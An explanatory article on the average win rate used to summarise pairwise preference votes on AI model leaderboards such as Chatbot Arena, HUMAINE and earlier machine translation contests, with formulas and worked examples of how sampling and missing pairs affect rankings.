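# Average win rate against all other models as a summary of pairwise human preference votes

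## Pairwise votes and where the average win rate comes from

The average win rate summarizes how often people prefer an AI model's answers to those of other models. In each comparison, two models answer the same prompt and a person votes for the better answer. The average win rate reduces many thousands of these votes to one percentage per model, which is the chance that the model beats an opponent drawn at random from the others on the list, counting only votes that pick a winner.

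Most of these votes come from public websites known as arenas. The best known opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS, and is now called Arena. It showed the average win rate as a bar chart, next to its better-known ratings. The calculation goes back to earlier contests between machine translation systems.

### How a vote works

A visitor to Chatbot Arena writes their own prompt, which can be of any kind. Two models answer, and the visitor reads the answers side by side without knowing which models wrote them. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described four possible votes: one answer is better, the other is better, "tie," or "both are bad." A visitor who can't choose after the first exchange can keep chatting with both models until one seems better.

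Voters see the models' names only after they vote. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post published about a week after the site opened, reports that the group analyzes only votes cast while the names were hidden. Replies sometimes reveal which model wrote them, so the operators also filter out conversations that contain words like "Claude" or "OpenAI."

Chiang and colleagues reasoned that a crowd of strangers would never share one standard for marking answers out of ten, but that anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. However, each vote carries very little information. It doesn't show how much better the winner was, and a tie or a "both are bad" vote has no winner. A vote that picks one of the two answers is a *decisive vote*, and the average win rate is calculated only from decisive votes.

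Crowd votes are somewhat noisy. Chiang and colleagues took a random sample of contests between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, and asked Berkeley graduate students to judge the same answers blind and check the facts. The crowd agreed with a given expert in 73% to 83% of cases, while two experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. The researchers attributed most of this gap to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Such careless votes pull a strong model's win rate toward 50%. GPT-4-Turbo beat Llama-2-13B 81% of the time in the crowd's votes, compared with 87% and 89% in the two experts' votes.

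### Two tables and one number

The operators can summarize the votes in two square tables, each with a row and a column for every model. Each cell in the first table contains a *pair win rate*, which is the share of decisive votes between the two models that the row model won. The matching cell in the second table contains the number of votes used to calculate that share.

In an invented example, 100 people compare models A and B. Forty-five prefer A, 30 prefer B, 15 call it a tie and 10 find both answers bad. The pair win rate uses only the 75 decisive votes, so A's rate against B is 45/75, or 60%, and B's against A is 40%. The count table shows 75 for this pair. Readers need the count as well as the win rate, because 60% of 75 votes is much weaker evidence than 60% of 7,500.

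Even the win rate for a single pair of models averages over very different prompts. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the open model Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another AI model as the judge instead of people. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% of those on movie recommendations. Its win rate against Llama across the whole site therefore depends on what visitors ask about.

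By January 2024 Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people on 50 models. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs, which is too many to take in at a glance, so a leaderboard needs one number per model.

The usual choice is a rating. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every competitor one strength and derives each win probability from the difference between two strengths. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

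P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The Elo system, familiar from chess, uses the same curve in different units:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

On this scale a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning. The original Elo system also changes a player's rating after each game in proportion to the gap between the actual result and the expected one. LMSYS first used Elo ratings of this kind but later switched to fitting Bradley–Terry strengths to the votes because, as Chiang and colleagues explained, they are better suited to statistical estimation.

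A model's average win rate is the mean of its win rates against each of the other models, with every opponent counting equally. If we pick one of the other models at random, and then pick a random decisive vote between the two, the average win rate is the probability that the vote went to the model in question. This is easier to interpret than a rating. Vicuna-13b led the first Chatbot Arena leaderboard with 1169 points, but a newcomer cannot interpret that number without knowing what the other models scored and how to convert a difference in ratings into odds.

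In November 2023 the *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard* had four figures to go with its ratings: the two tables, a chart of the uncertainty in the Elo estimates, and a chart with this caption:

> Average Win Rate Against All Other Models (Assuming Uniform Sampling and No Ties)

The bracket contains two assumptions. "Uniform sampling" means that every pair of models is equally likely to come before a voter, so all opponents deserve equal weight. "No ties" means that every voter picks a winner, and the calculation meets this assumption by discarding ties.

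LMSYS first favored pairings it expected to be strong, then switched to uniform sampling, and added a new model near the end of the first week, so the counts were uneven from the start. By the time of the 2024 paper, the site was deliberately sending more votes to pairs of similar quality, where the outcome was least certain. The interface also had two buttons for declining to choose. The caption assumes uniform sampling and no ties, so the chart estimates how each model would do under conditions that differ from those on the site.

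### Machine translation contests

Machine translation researchers had already faced the problem of turning pairwise judgments into one ranking. From 2006, the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) ran regular contests in which systems from many laboratories translated the same news articles and people judged the output. By 2012, a judge saw a source sentence with five translations and ranked them from best to worst, with ties allowed. Each set of five gave ten pairwise comparisons, so the organizers had much the same kind of data as an arena.

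Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues (2012), in *Findings of the 2012 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, scored each system in the 2012 contest by dividing its wins by the sum of its wins and losses. They excluded ties after a dispute over whether counting ties favored systems that resembled many others. This ratio, the *pooled win rate*, combines all decisive comparisons, so an opponent that a system met often counts for more than one it met rarely.

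The score therefore depends on which opponents a system happens to face, and the organizers had seen this affect results. In some earlier contests, participants could not judge their own systems. If a team with one of the best systems did a lot of judging, its system was missing from all of those comparisons, so its rivals faced weaker opponents on average and their scores rose. Judges noticed because the rankings updated live while they worked. Until 2011, the organizers also included human translations as a control. Judges very clearly preferred these, so a system that happened to face them more often than its competitors did looked worse than it was.

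Callison-Burch and colleagues set out a remedy under the name Expected Wins. They took the idea from European football leagues, where every team plays every other team and the results decide the table. Their formula works out the win rate for each pair first and only then averages over opponents:

score(i) = 1/(n − 1) × the sum, over all other systems j, of w(i,j) / (w(i,j) + w(j,i))

The average win rate is calculated from *n*, the number of systems, and w(i,j), the number of times system *i* beat system *j*. In June 2012 it was one of five ranking methods that the organizers compared on the English–German data.

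That December, Philipp Koehn, one of the organizers, described the score in *Simulating Human Judgment in Machine Translation Evaluation Campaigns* as "the expectation of a win against a randomly chosen opponent system." His printed formula divides by *n*, the number of systems, when it should divide by *n* − 1, the number of opponents. Under that formula, a system that won every comparison in a contest of 15 would score only 93%. The organizers' June scores show that they had in fact divided by *n* − 1. The two win rates in each pair add up to 1, so dividing by *n* − 1 makes the scores of all the systems average exactly one half. The 15 English–German scores average 0.500, whereas dividing by 15 would have given 0.467.

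Later accounts differ on when WMT made the new formula official. Koehn wrote that the 2012 ranking used the pooled ratio. Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014), in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, attributed the averaged formula to both 2012 and 2013. Koehn was right. Callison-Burch and colleagues printed the pooled ratio and named it as that year's official score, and their results fit it. For several English–German systems the two formulas round to different second decimals, and the official table has the pooled value each time:

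| System, English–German 2012 | Pooled win rate | Average win rate | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBMT-3 | 0.627 | 0.622 | 0.63 |
| RBMT-1 | 0.557 | 0.553 | 0.56 |
| LIMSI | 0.547 | 0.543 | 0.55 |

A year later, Bojar, Buck and colleagues (2013) switched to Expected Wins in *Findings of the 2013 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*. They noted that a side contest on automatic metrics still used the 2012 method and "not the expected wins," which implies that the two methods differ. Confusing them is understandable, because an earlier passage in the same paper still describes the pooled ratio.

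Bojar and colleagues explained the number in more detail than Koehn had. It is the probability that a randomly chosen judge ranks a system's translation of a randomly chosen sentence above that of a randomly chosen opposing system. They had close to a million pairwise judgments, compared with about 100,000 the year before. Scores for the 19 systems that translated Russian into English ranged from 0.215 to 0.657, so even the best would have lost about one decisive comparison in three.

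The average win rate was WMT's official score for only one contest. In 2014 the organizers replaced it with a version of TrueSkill, a rating method that Microsoft had developed to match players on Xbox Live. TrueSkill keeps an estimate of each competitor's skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is, and it updates both after each comparison. Surprising results change the skill estimates much more than expected ones, and the changes shrink as the uncertainty falls.

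Sakaguchi and colleagues, who adapted TrueSkill to translation, objected that simple ratios of wins to losses ignore the difficulty of each matchup, so a system can rank highly by meeting weak opponents. This objection applies fully to the pooled win rate. It applies less to the average win rate, which gives every opponent the same weight no matter how often the two met, although a pair with only a handful of votes can still distort it. They also objected that WMT spread its judgments evenly over all pairs, including those with a predictable winner. "Why spend precious human time on redundantly affirming predictable outcomes?" they asked. TrueSkill can identify close matches as judgments come in and assign judges to them. Chatbot Arena later concentrated its votes on close matches for much the same reason.

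### Wiki surveys

The same question came up in survey research, where the competitors were ideas. *Wiki Surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2015) describes All Our Ideas, a website where respondents see two proposals and click on the better one or on "I can't decide." They can also add their own proposals for later respondents to vote on. The New York City Mayor's Office used the site from October 2010 to collect suggestions for "a greener, greater New York City." The survey started with 25 ideas. Over about four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and contributed 464 more ideas.

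Salganik and Levy scored each idea from 0 to 100 by the estimated chance that a randomly chosen respondent would prefer it to a randomly chosen idea. An idea with a score of 50 is as likely to win as to lose. The WMT definition has almost the same wording, with a judge in place of the respondent.

Salganik and Levy could not simply average win rates, because most pairs of ideas had none. If all the new ideas had entered the pool, there would have been 489 ideas and 119,316 possible pairs, nearly four times as many pairs as responses. They therefore first fitted a statistical model, related to Bradley–Terry, that estimates how much each respondent values each idea, including ideas the respondent never saw. They then computed the chance of a win for every respondent and every pair of ideas, and averaged those chances. The result measures the same thing as the average win rate, but its accuracy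 depends on the model that fills in the missing comparisons. An average of raw votes needs no such model, provided that every pair has enough votes.

### What leaderboards show in 2026

Arena's main display shows ratings, not win rates. For each model it reports a score with a confidence interval, a raw rank, and a "rank spread" from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. While it was called LMArena, the site released a package named Arena-Rank to compute its leaderboards, replacing the older FastChat code that had drawn the average win rate chart.

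Some of Arena's newer scores don't measure wins over an opponent. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), its leaderboard for AI agents includes a "Steerability" score. Until September 30, this score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass. Arena changed the score to cover every turn of the conversation, so a model now also gets credit for needing fewer corrections.

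Win rates are still used elsewhere. *Reliable, Reproducible, and Really Fast Leaderboards with Evalica* (2024) describes Evalica, a software package for building leaderboards that computes the average win rate alongside Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings. The arena of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) still publishes both of the original tables. In August 2026, its *Model Rankings* gave each model's win rate against each opponent, with ties excluded, and the number of decisive votes for every pair. A model's average win rate is the mean of its row in the win-rate table.

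## How the average is computed from votes

Take a list of M models and write p(i,j) for model *i*'s pair win rate against model *j*. WMT's formula for the average win rate then becomes

average(i) = 1/(M − 1) × the sum, over all other models j, of p(i,j)

The formula works for items of any kind. Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017) used it in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons*, with the true probability that *i* beats *j* in place of p(i,j). Nobody can observe that probability, so a leaderboard's average, which uses the share of votes, is an estimate.

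### Four models

In this invented example, voters compared four models, X, S, Y and W, and cast 2,200 decisive votes. Each cell gives the row model's pair win rate against the column model, with the number of decisive votes in brackets.

| | vs. X | vs. S | vs. Y | vs. W | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | – | 50% (900) | 55% (100) | 90% (100) | 65.0% |
| **S** | 50% (900) | – | 55% (100) | 88% (100) | 64.3% |
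| **Y** | 45% (100) | 45% (100) | – | 85% (900) | 58.3% |
| **W** | 10% (100) | 12% (100) | 15% (900) | – | 12.3% |

With four models, every average has three terms:

- X: (50 + 55 + 90) / 3 = 195 / 3 = 65.0%
- S: (50 + 55 + 88) / 3 = 193 / 3 = 64.3%
- Y: (45 + 45 + 85) / 3 = 175 / 3 = 58.3%
- W: (10 + 12 + 15) / 3 = 37 / 3 = 12.3%

X and S each won half of the 900 votes between them, and both beat Y 55% of the time. X leads only because it won 90 of its 100 votes against W, while S won 88. If two of the voters who chose X over W had chosen W instead, X and S would tie for first place.

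The vote counts in brackets don't appear in the calculation. One vote in the X–W pair moves X's average by a third of a point, and one vote in the X–S pair moves it by about 0.04 points, a ninth as much. The pooled win rate, which weights every vote equally, would put Y first with 77.7%.

### Why the averages center on 50%

As with the WMT scores, the average win rates of all the models on a list have a mean of exactly 50%, because the two win rates in each pair add up to 100%. This holds only if voters have compared every pair. In the four-model table, the averages add up to 200%.

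One model's average win rate can rise only if other models' averages fall. If every model on the list improved by the same amount, no average would change. If a model's average drops from 65% to 60% in a month, its answers may have gotten worse, or its opponents may have gotten better.

The total is also fixed when the judge is an AI model. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had six models answer the 80 two-part questions of MT-bench, which cover subjects such as writing, math and coding. AI models and 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, then judged the answers. With ties left out, GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it was the judge than when people were, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher when it was the judge. In each case, the other five models' averages had to fall by the same total amount. Zheng and colleagues had too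 little data to tell whether the two models really favored their own answers, and both also favored some other models.

A reader can use the 50% rule to check how published win rates treat ties. Zheng and colleagues list win rates on reasoning questions for four of their six models: 49.3% for GPT-4, 32.6% for GPT-3.5, 20.1% for Vicuna-13B and 7.8% for LLaMA-13B. These add up to 109.8%. All six should add up to 300%, so the other two models, Claude and Alpaca, would need about 190% between them. They could reach at most 180%, even if they won every vote against the other four, because they have to share the votes from their own match. The table almost certainly counts ties in the total without crediting them to either model. Zheng and colleagues say that the average can include ties or leave them out.

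### How Arena's code calculated it

The code for Chatbot Arena's chart was part of FastChat, which LMSYS describes as the release repository for the site and for its own model, Vicuna. The chart was still on the leaderboard page dated March 29 (LMSYS, 2024), with the same caption as the previous November. By that March, the site had over 500,000 votes.

The code starts from a list of votes. Each entry has the names of models A and B, lettered by their position on the screen, and a label for the result. The code first removes votes from people who could see the models' names, then drops every vote whose label contains the word "tie." This also removes "both are bad" votes, which the site stored as "tie (bothbad)." The ratings on the same page included ties and "both are bad" votes, and counted each as half a win for both models.

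Next, the code makes one table of wins by model A and another of wins by model B. It flips the second table so that its rows and columns match the first, then adds the two together. Suppose X and Y met in 100 votes. X was model A in 60 of them and won 36, and was model B in the other 40 and won 19. The code adds 36 and 19, divides by 100, and gets a win rate of 55%.

Adding the wins in this way cancels the effect of voters' preference for one side of the screen only if each model appears equally often on both sides. In this example, X won 60% of its votes as model A but 47.5% as model B. With 50 votes on each side, its win rate would have been about 54%.

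The order of the answers can sway AI judges very strongly. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, producing pairs of very similar answers, and asked judges to compare each pair in both orders. Claude-v1 favored whichever answer came first 75% of the time. GPT-4 reached the same verdict in both orders for only 65% of the pairs. The researchers therefore counted a win only if the judge picked the same answer both times, and called everything else a tie. An average that leaves out ties also leaves out these contradictory verdicts.

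The last step is to take the mean of each row. The cell for a model against itself has zero wins out of zero votes, which the software treats as missing and skips when it takes the mean. The code therefore divides by M − 1 without an explicit instruction to do so.

#### Pairs that never met

Two different models that were never compared also have zero wins out of zero votes, so the code skips that pair. Each model's average then covers fewer opponents than the caption describes, and the chart does not show this.

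If no votes had compared X and W, X's average would be (50 + 55) / 2 = 52.5%, and X would drop from first place to third. X would trail S by almost 12 points despite having the same record against every opponent they shared, because S's average would include an easy opponent, W, and X's would not. W's average would rise slightly, to 13.5%. The mean of the four averages would be 47.2%, so checking the 50% rule can also reveal missing pairs.

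A very small sample can also leave a model's whole row blank. If the model has never won as model A, it has no row in the first table, and adding the two tables loses any wins it had as model B. This is unlikely to matter on a site with hundreds of thousands of votes, but it could matter to someone who reuses the code on a few dozen.

#### Only the top 25

The chart also leaves out most weaker models. The code calculates every model's average, keeps the 25 highest, and then recalculates the averages using only those 25 models. According to a comment in the code, the limit is there "to make plots smaller," but it also changes the averages. "All Other Models" in the caption means the other 24 on the chart. The site had about 50 models in January 2024, so each bar would cover 24 of a model's roughly 49 opponents.

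A limit of three would have this effect on the four-model table:

| Model | Average over all opponents | Average over the top three only |
|---|---|---|
| X | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| S | 64.3% | 52.5% |
| Y | 58.3% | 45.0% |

All three averages fall because the easiest opponent is gone, and X loses its lead over S. The averages on the shortened chart again have a mean of 50%. A model in the middle of the top 25 would therefore average near 50% even if it beat nearly every model ranked below the top 25.

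The code picks the 25 models for the two square tables by rating, which is not how it picks models for the bar chart. A model near the cutoff could appear in the bar chart but not in the tables, or the reverse, and a reader who checks a bar against its table row could get a different number.

These steps take little computing. *Reliable, Reproducible, and Really Fast Leaderboards with Evalica* reports that Evalica computes average win rates from 9,000 comparisons of 59 language models in about five milliseconds. But 59 models form 1,711 pairs, so that dataset has only about five comparisons per pair on average. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models, so a direct average can quickly run short of votes as models are added.

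### Filling in the gaps with a model

The alternative is to fit a statistical model to the votes and average its expected results, as Salganik and Levy did with their wiki surveys. This amounts to simulating a round-robin, a contest in which every competitor meets every other equally often.

Chatbot Arena could have averaged either observed or predicted win rates from the start. In the site's first post, Chiang and colleagues published the observed win rate for each pair of models next to the rate predicted from their Elo ratings.

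The Bradley–Terry model estimates a missing win rate by multiplying odds. Suppose again that X and W were never compared. X and S are even, so the odds of X beating S are 1 to 1. S beats W 88% of the time, which is odds of 7.3 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 7.3 to 1 that X beats W, or 88%. Using Y instead of S, the odds of X beating Y (55/45) times the odds of Y beating W (85/15) are 6.9 to 1, or 87.4%. Fitting the model to all the votes at once would give a figure close to these two.

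With a value of 88% for the missing pair, X's average is 64.3%, which is much closer to its 65.0% in the complete table than the 52.5% that comes from skipping W. However, S also has 64.3%, so this estimate doesn't show which of the two is ahead. X's lead in the complete table came from beating W slightly more often than the model would predict.

Some models were never on Arena at the same time, so their win rates against each other can only be estimated from fitted ratings. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) fits Bradley–Terry ratings to 1,795,852 Arena votes, counting both kinds of tie as half a win. It then pairs every appearance of a model in August 2024 with every appearance of a model in May 2023 and averages the expected scores. Because the average runs over appearances, models that the site showed more often count for more.

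#### HUMAINE's Winshare

The HUMAINE leaderboard, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), uses a model-based average as its main score. The research recruitment company Prolific built it to compare 28 models. Unlike Chatbot Arena, which takes votes from anyone who visits, HUMAINE paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain £9 an hour to take part. It recruited enough people from each of 22 groups defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation.

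In HUMAINE, participants choose a topic and talk to two unnamed models, sending every message to both. After at least three exchanges, they pick a winner or call a tie on each of five questions. Four cover particular qualities, such as communication style, and the fifth is which model was better overall. An AI model checks for careless messages and warns the people who send them. HUMAINE removed anyone who got three warnings, less than 1.6% of participants.

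A direct average would not work well here. The 28 models form 378 pairs, and each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, an average of about five to seven per pair. The comparisons are also unevenly spread. HUMAINE uses TrueSkill to choose the matchups whose outcome is hardest to predict, so it seldom compares a strong model with a weak one.

Petrova and colleagues fit a version of the Bradley–Terry model that also predicts ties. It estimates an overall skill for each AI model, plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. They then weight the adjustments by census figures so that the scores describe the two countries' populations instead of the study's participants.

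From the fitted skills they compute a score called Winshare:

points(i,j) = P(i beats j) + ½ × P(i and j tie)

Winshare(i) = the sum, over all other models j, of points(i,j)

If a model has a 55% chance of beating an opponent and a 10% chance of a tie, that match adds 0.60 points to its score. With 27 opponents, the maximum score is 27 points. The mean score is always 13.5, because each match adds exactly one point to the total and the 378 points are divided among 28 models. Average win rates have a mean of 50% for the same reason.

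Dividing Winshare by 27 gives an average win rate that counts each tie as half a win. A score of 18 points, for example, becomes 66.7%. In the four-model table, which has no ties, X would score 0.50 + 0.55 + 0.90 = 1.95 points out of 3, and dividing by 3 gives the same 65.0% as before.

The model also captures uncertainty by producing many sets of skills that are plausible given the votes. Petrova and colleagues calculate each language model's Winshare from every set and publish its mean across the sets as the score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 95.6% of the sets, which they report as a 95.6% probability that it is the best of the 28.

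They could also rank the models separately for each group. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Five to seven comparisons per pair would have been too few for such rankings without a statistical model that uses information from the other groups to estimate each group's ranking. However, this model initially assumes that group differences are small, so the ranking for a group with few votes will tend to look more like everyone else's than it really is.

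#### When the filled-in results are wrong

A model-based average uses the win rate implied by the fitted skills for every pair, even pairs with plenty of votes. If the votes on a pair give a different win rate, the average still uses the fitted one. If a pair has no votes, there is no direct evidence to correct the fitted win rate.

Pananjady and colleagues worked out how much the choice of statistical model matters when some pairs have no votes. If each item has a strength and a known curve turns differences in strength into probabilities, as in Bradley–Terry, the comparisons only need to link every item to every other, directly or through other items. With enough votes on the pairs that were compared, the win probabilities for the remaining pairs can then be estimated.

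The Bradley–Terry curve can be replaced with a weaker assumption that a better item does at least as well as a worse one against any given opponent. This seems safer, and it allows many patterns of results that Bradley–Terry rules out. But with some networks of comparisons, even unlimited votes can't determine the win rates for the missing pairs.

The four-model table shows why. Suppose X and W were never compared. Because X is better than Y, the weaker assumption implies that X would beat W at least as often as Y does, which is 85% of the time, but it sets no upper limit below 100%. X's average could therefore be anywhere from 63.3% to 68.3%, a range that includes S's 64.3%. More votes on the other five pairs would not narrow that range. Bradley–Terry's estimate that X would beat W about 88% of the time comes from the shape of its curve.

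The error would be much larger than this if the better of two models always won 75% of the time, however small the difference between them, and a site compared every newcomer with only one older model. Two newcomers better than the older model would each beat it 75% of the time, so Bradley–Terry would give them the same strength and predict an even match. In fact, the better newcomer would beat the other 75% of the time.

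Pananjady and colleagues found that if items are assigned to places in the network at random, good estimates are possible for many networks under the weaker assumption too. HUMAINE's matchups aren't random in this way, because TrueSkill chooses opponents by their estimated skill. The pairs with the fewest votes tend to be the most lopsided, and HUMAINE's scores depend most on the shape of the curve for those pairs.

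Researchers can at least test whether a single scale of strength fits the votes, without choosing a curve. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) does this for choices made by language models, and it uses the average win rate, under the name Borda count, as a stand-in for strength. If strength decides the results, then the further apart two items' averages are, the more often the higher one should win. In the four-model table it does:

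| Pair | Gap between averages, in points | Win rate of the higher model |
|---|---|---|
| X–S | 0.7 | 50% |
| S–Y | 6.0 | 55% |
| X–Y | 6.7 | 55% |
| Y–W | 46.0 | 85% |
| S–W | 52.0 | 88% |
| X–W | 52.7 | 90% |

The win rate never falls as the gap between two models grows, so a single scale of strength can account for all six results. Many curves relating the gap to the win rate would meet this condition, and they would give different win rates for two models that were never compared.

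## What the uniform-sampling assumption does

"Uniform sampling" can describe how a site picks the two models for each vote, or how much each opponent counts in the final figure. The average win rate counts every opponent equally, even if the site collected nine times as many votes on one pair as on another.

The caption on Chatbot Arena's chart refers to this equal weighting, not to how the site picked pairs of models. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues also defined their scores for a uniform distribution over all pairs.

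### Pooling the same votes

The pooled win rate takes its weights from the vote counts. If n(i,j) is the number of decisive votes between models *i* and *j*, then

pooled(i) = the sum, over all other models j, of n(i,j) × p(i,j), divided by the sum of n(i,j)

If a model has the same number of votes against every opponent, the counts cancel and the formula gives the average win rate. In the four-model table the counts are very uneven, and the two figures disagree about which model is best:

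| Model | Wins | Decisive votes | Pooled win rate | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Y** | 855 | 1,100 | 77.7% | 58.3% |
| **X** | 595 | 1,100 | 54.1% | 65.0% |
| **S** | 593 | 1,100 | 53.9% | 64.3% |
| **W** | 157 | 1,100 | 14.3% | 12.3% |

Y moves from third place to first, although it lost to both X and S more often than it won. It rises because 900 of its 1,100 votes were against W, which it beat 85% of the time. X and S had 900 votes against each other, which they split evenly, and only 100 each against W.

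The gap between the two figures equals the covariance, across a model's opponents, between the number of votes and the win rate, divided by the mean number of votes per opponent. For Y, the gap is 19.4 points. It is positive when a model mostly meets opponents it beats easily, and negative when it mostly meets difficult ones. If the counts are uneven but uncorrelated with the win rates, the two figures happen to agree. In WMT's 2012 contest, where the counts were fairly even, the two figures differed by half a point or less for each of the systems compared earlier.

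All four models in the table have 1,100 votes, so a site can show every model equally often and still produce this reversal. Uniform sampling in the caption's sense is much stricter, because it requires every *pair* to appear equally often. The 50% check doesn't detect the problem, because the pooled win rates also average 50% when every model has the same number of votes.

### Giving each vote a weight

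We can get the average win rate directly from individual votes by giving each one a weight of 1 divided by the number of votes on its pair. A vote between X and S then has a weight of 1/900, and a vote between X and W has a weight of 1/100. X's weighted wins are

450/900 + 55/100 + 90/100 = 1.95

The weights of its votes add up to 1 for each opponent, or 3 in total, and 1.95/3 is the same 65.0% as before. Averaging by pair therefore weights each vote in inverse proportion to the number of votes its pair has.

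Chiang and colleagues weighted each vote by one over the probability that the site would pick its pair, instead of one over the number of votes the pair received. They used these weights both to estimate the table of win rates and to fit the Bradley–Terry strengths. The fit needs them because a single strength per model can't reproduce every pair's win rate exactly, so without weights the fitted strengths would match the pairs with many votes more closely than the rest. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, weighted and unweighted fits would give the same strengths once there were enough votes.

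In July 2025, LMArena adopted what it called an improved scheme, which weights votes inversely to how often they appear. It said vote counts were uneven because new models start with few votes and retired models can't collect more. The scheme widens the confidence intervals, so more models tie in the rankings. LMArena later included it in its Arena-Rank package.

### How Arena picks pairs

In its first week, Chatbot Arena collected about 4,700 votes on nine models. That averages roughly 130 per pair, but the counts were uneven because Chiang and colleagues changed how they chose pairs during the week. A model added late, as one was near the end of that week, also has fewer votes against every opponent, even if the site samples uniformly from then on. It would therefore count for less in the other models' pooled win rates than the models that started on the first day.

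The 2024 paper introduced a rule that picks pairs according to how much the site would learn from another vote. In simplified notation, Chiang and colleagues set

P(pick a pair) ∝ √(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

Here *n* is the number of votes the pair already has and *v* is an estimate of how much those votes vary. The first square root is proportional to the width of the confidence interval around the pair's win rate, and the second is proportional to what that width would be after one more vote. The rule therefore favors pairs whose intervals would shrink the most.

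The rule mainly favors pairs with few votes. If votes on two pairs vary equally, it is about 27 times as likely to pick a pair with 100 votes as one with 900. It also somewhat favors evenly matched pairs, because their results are harder to predict. With the usual variance for a two-way vote, p(1 − p), an evenly matched pair would end up with only about 23% more votes than a pair that splits 90 to 10. A site that followed this rule for long enough would have fairly even vote counts across pairs.

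By 2025 the site's stated policy was different. New models had a sampling weight of 5 until they reached 3,000 votes, the ten models with the highest scores had a weight of 3 "to ensure the best community experience," and other released models had a weight of 1 (LMArena, 2025). LMArena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if the same series had two newer ones, or if more than three providers offered better models for the same price or less.

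Weights like these are less harmful than the matchmaking in the four-model table. Suppose X and S have a weight of 3, Y and W have a weight of 1, and each pair's number of votes is proportional to the product of its two weights. X and S then meet each other nine times as often as Y and W do. The pooled win rates are 59.0% for X, 58.6% for S, 50.7% for Y and 11.6% for W. All four are lower than the average win rates, because every model meets strong opponents more often, but the order is the same. The gap between X and Y grows from 6.7 points to 8.3 because Y has two strong opponents and X has only one.

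The policy no longer includes these numbers. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 30, 2026) describes a public model's chance of being picked as "typically uniform," with adjustments such as extra votes for new and leading models. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, apparently a newer version, keeps the phrase but drops the examples, mentioning only adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience." An outsider therefore can't work out the sampling probabilities from the policy and has to count the votes.

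In both versions, "uniform" refers to each model's chance of being picked, and the four-model table shows that pairs can still have unequal counts. Arena also guarantees only that 20% of battles will be between two public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased model. Unreleased models aren't on the leaderboard, so an average over the listed models can't use those votes.

Arena responds that its scores stay unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set," because the calculation reweights the votes. This is reasonable as a claim about how often models meet. Differences in how often pairs meet don't bias the average win rate either, provided that every pair has votes.

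### How uneven the sampling became

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the sampling from outside. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the site, and they began the study after noticing that one Cohere model seemed to get few votes. They combined several sources covering about two million battles and 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025.

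They defined a model's sampling rate as the share of a day's battles that include it. If a site drew evenly from 40 models, each would be in 5% of battles. For each company, Singh and colleagues looked for the highest rate that any of its models reached on any day:

| Company | Highest daily sampling rate of any model |
|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI | 34% |
| xAI | 22.0% |
| Meta | 17.9% |
| Reka | 3.3% |

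These figures somewhat exaggerate the usual differences. They come from about 5,800 battles the researchers collected between January and March 2025, or around 65 a day if spread evenly. With so few battles, the highest daily rate is partly luck, and a company with more models on the site has more chances of a high rate. Still, luck is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Singh and colleagues also found no evidence that the site was using the 2024 rule and urged Arena to return to it.

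Removals were another source of imbalance. Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that the sampling rates of 205 of the 243 models had fallen to nearly zero without an announcement. These included 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of models with downloadable weights and 89% of fully open-source models.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* confirms that the site favored some models. LMArena said that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve users' experience, and that the biggest labs often have several of the best models. It also promised to mark retired models clearly, and its May 2025 policy committed to listing them publicly from June 15.

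The two sides also disagreed about what share of the votes went to open models. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% and gave its own as 40.9%. Most of this dispute is about definitions, because LMArena's figure covers both fully open-source models and models with downloadable weights. Singh and colleagues put these at 8.9% and 29.7%, or 38.6% in total.

Whether Arena sampled a model more often for its quality or for its maker doesn't matter to the average win rate. The extra votes make the model's win rate against each opponent more precise but don't change how much each opponent counts. A pooled win rate would change with Arena's sampling policy, even if every model and voter stayed the same.

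### Uneven counts without matchmaking

Counts can also be uneven when nobody intends them to be. *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar et al., 2011) studied the 2010 translation contest, in which the organizers chose systems uniformly at random. Even so, among systems translating English into Czech, those that people judged more often tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.558).

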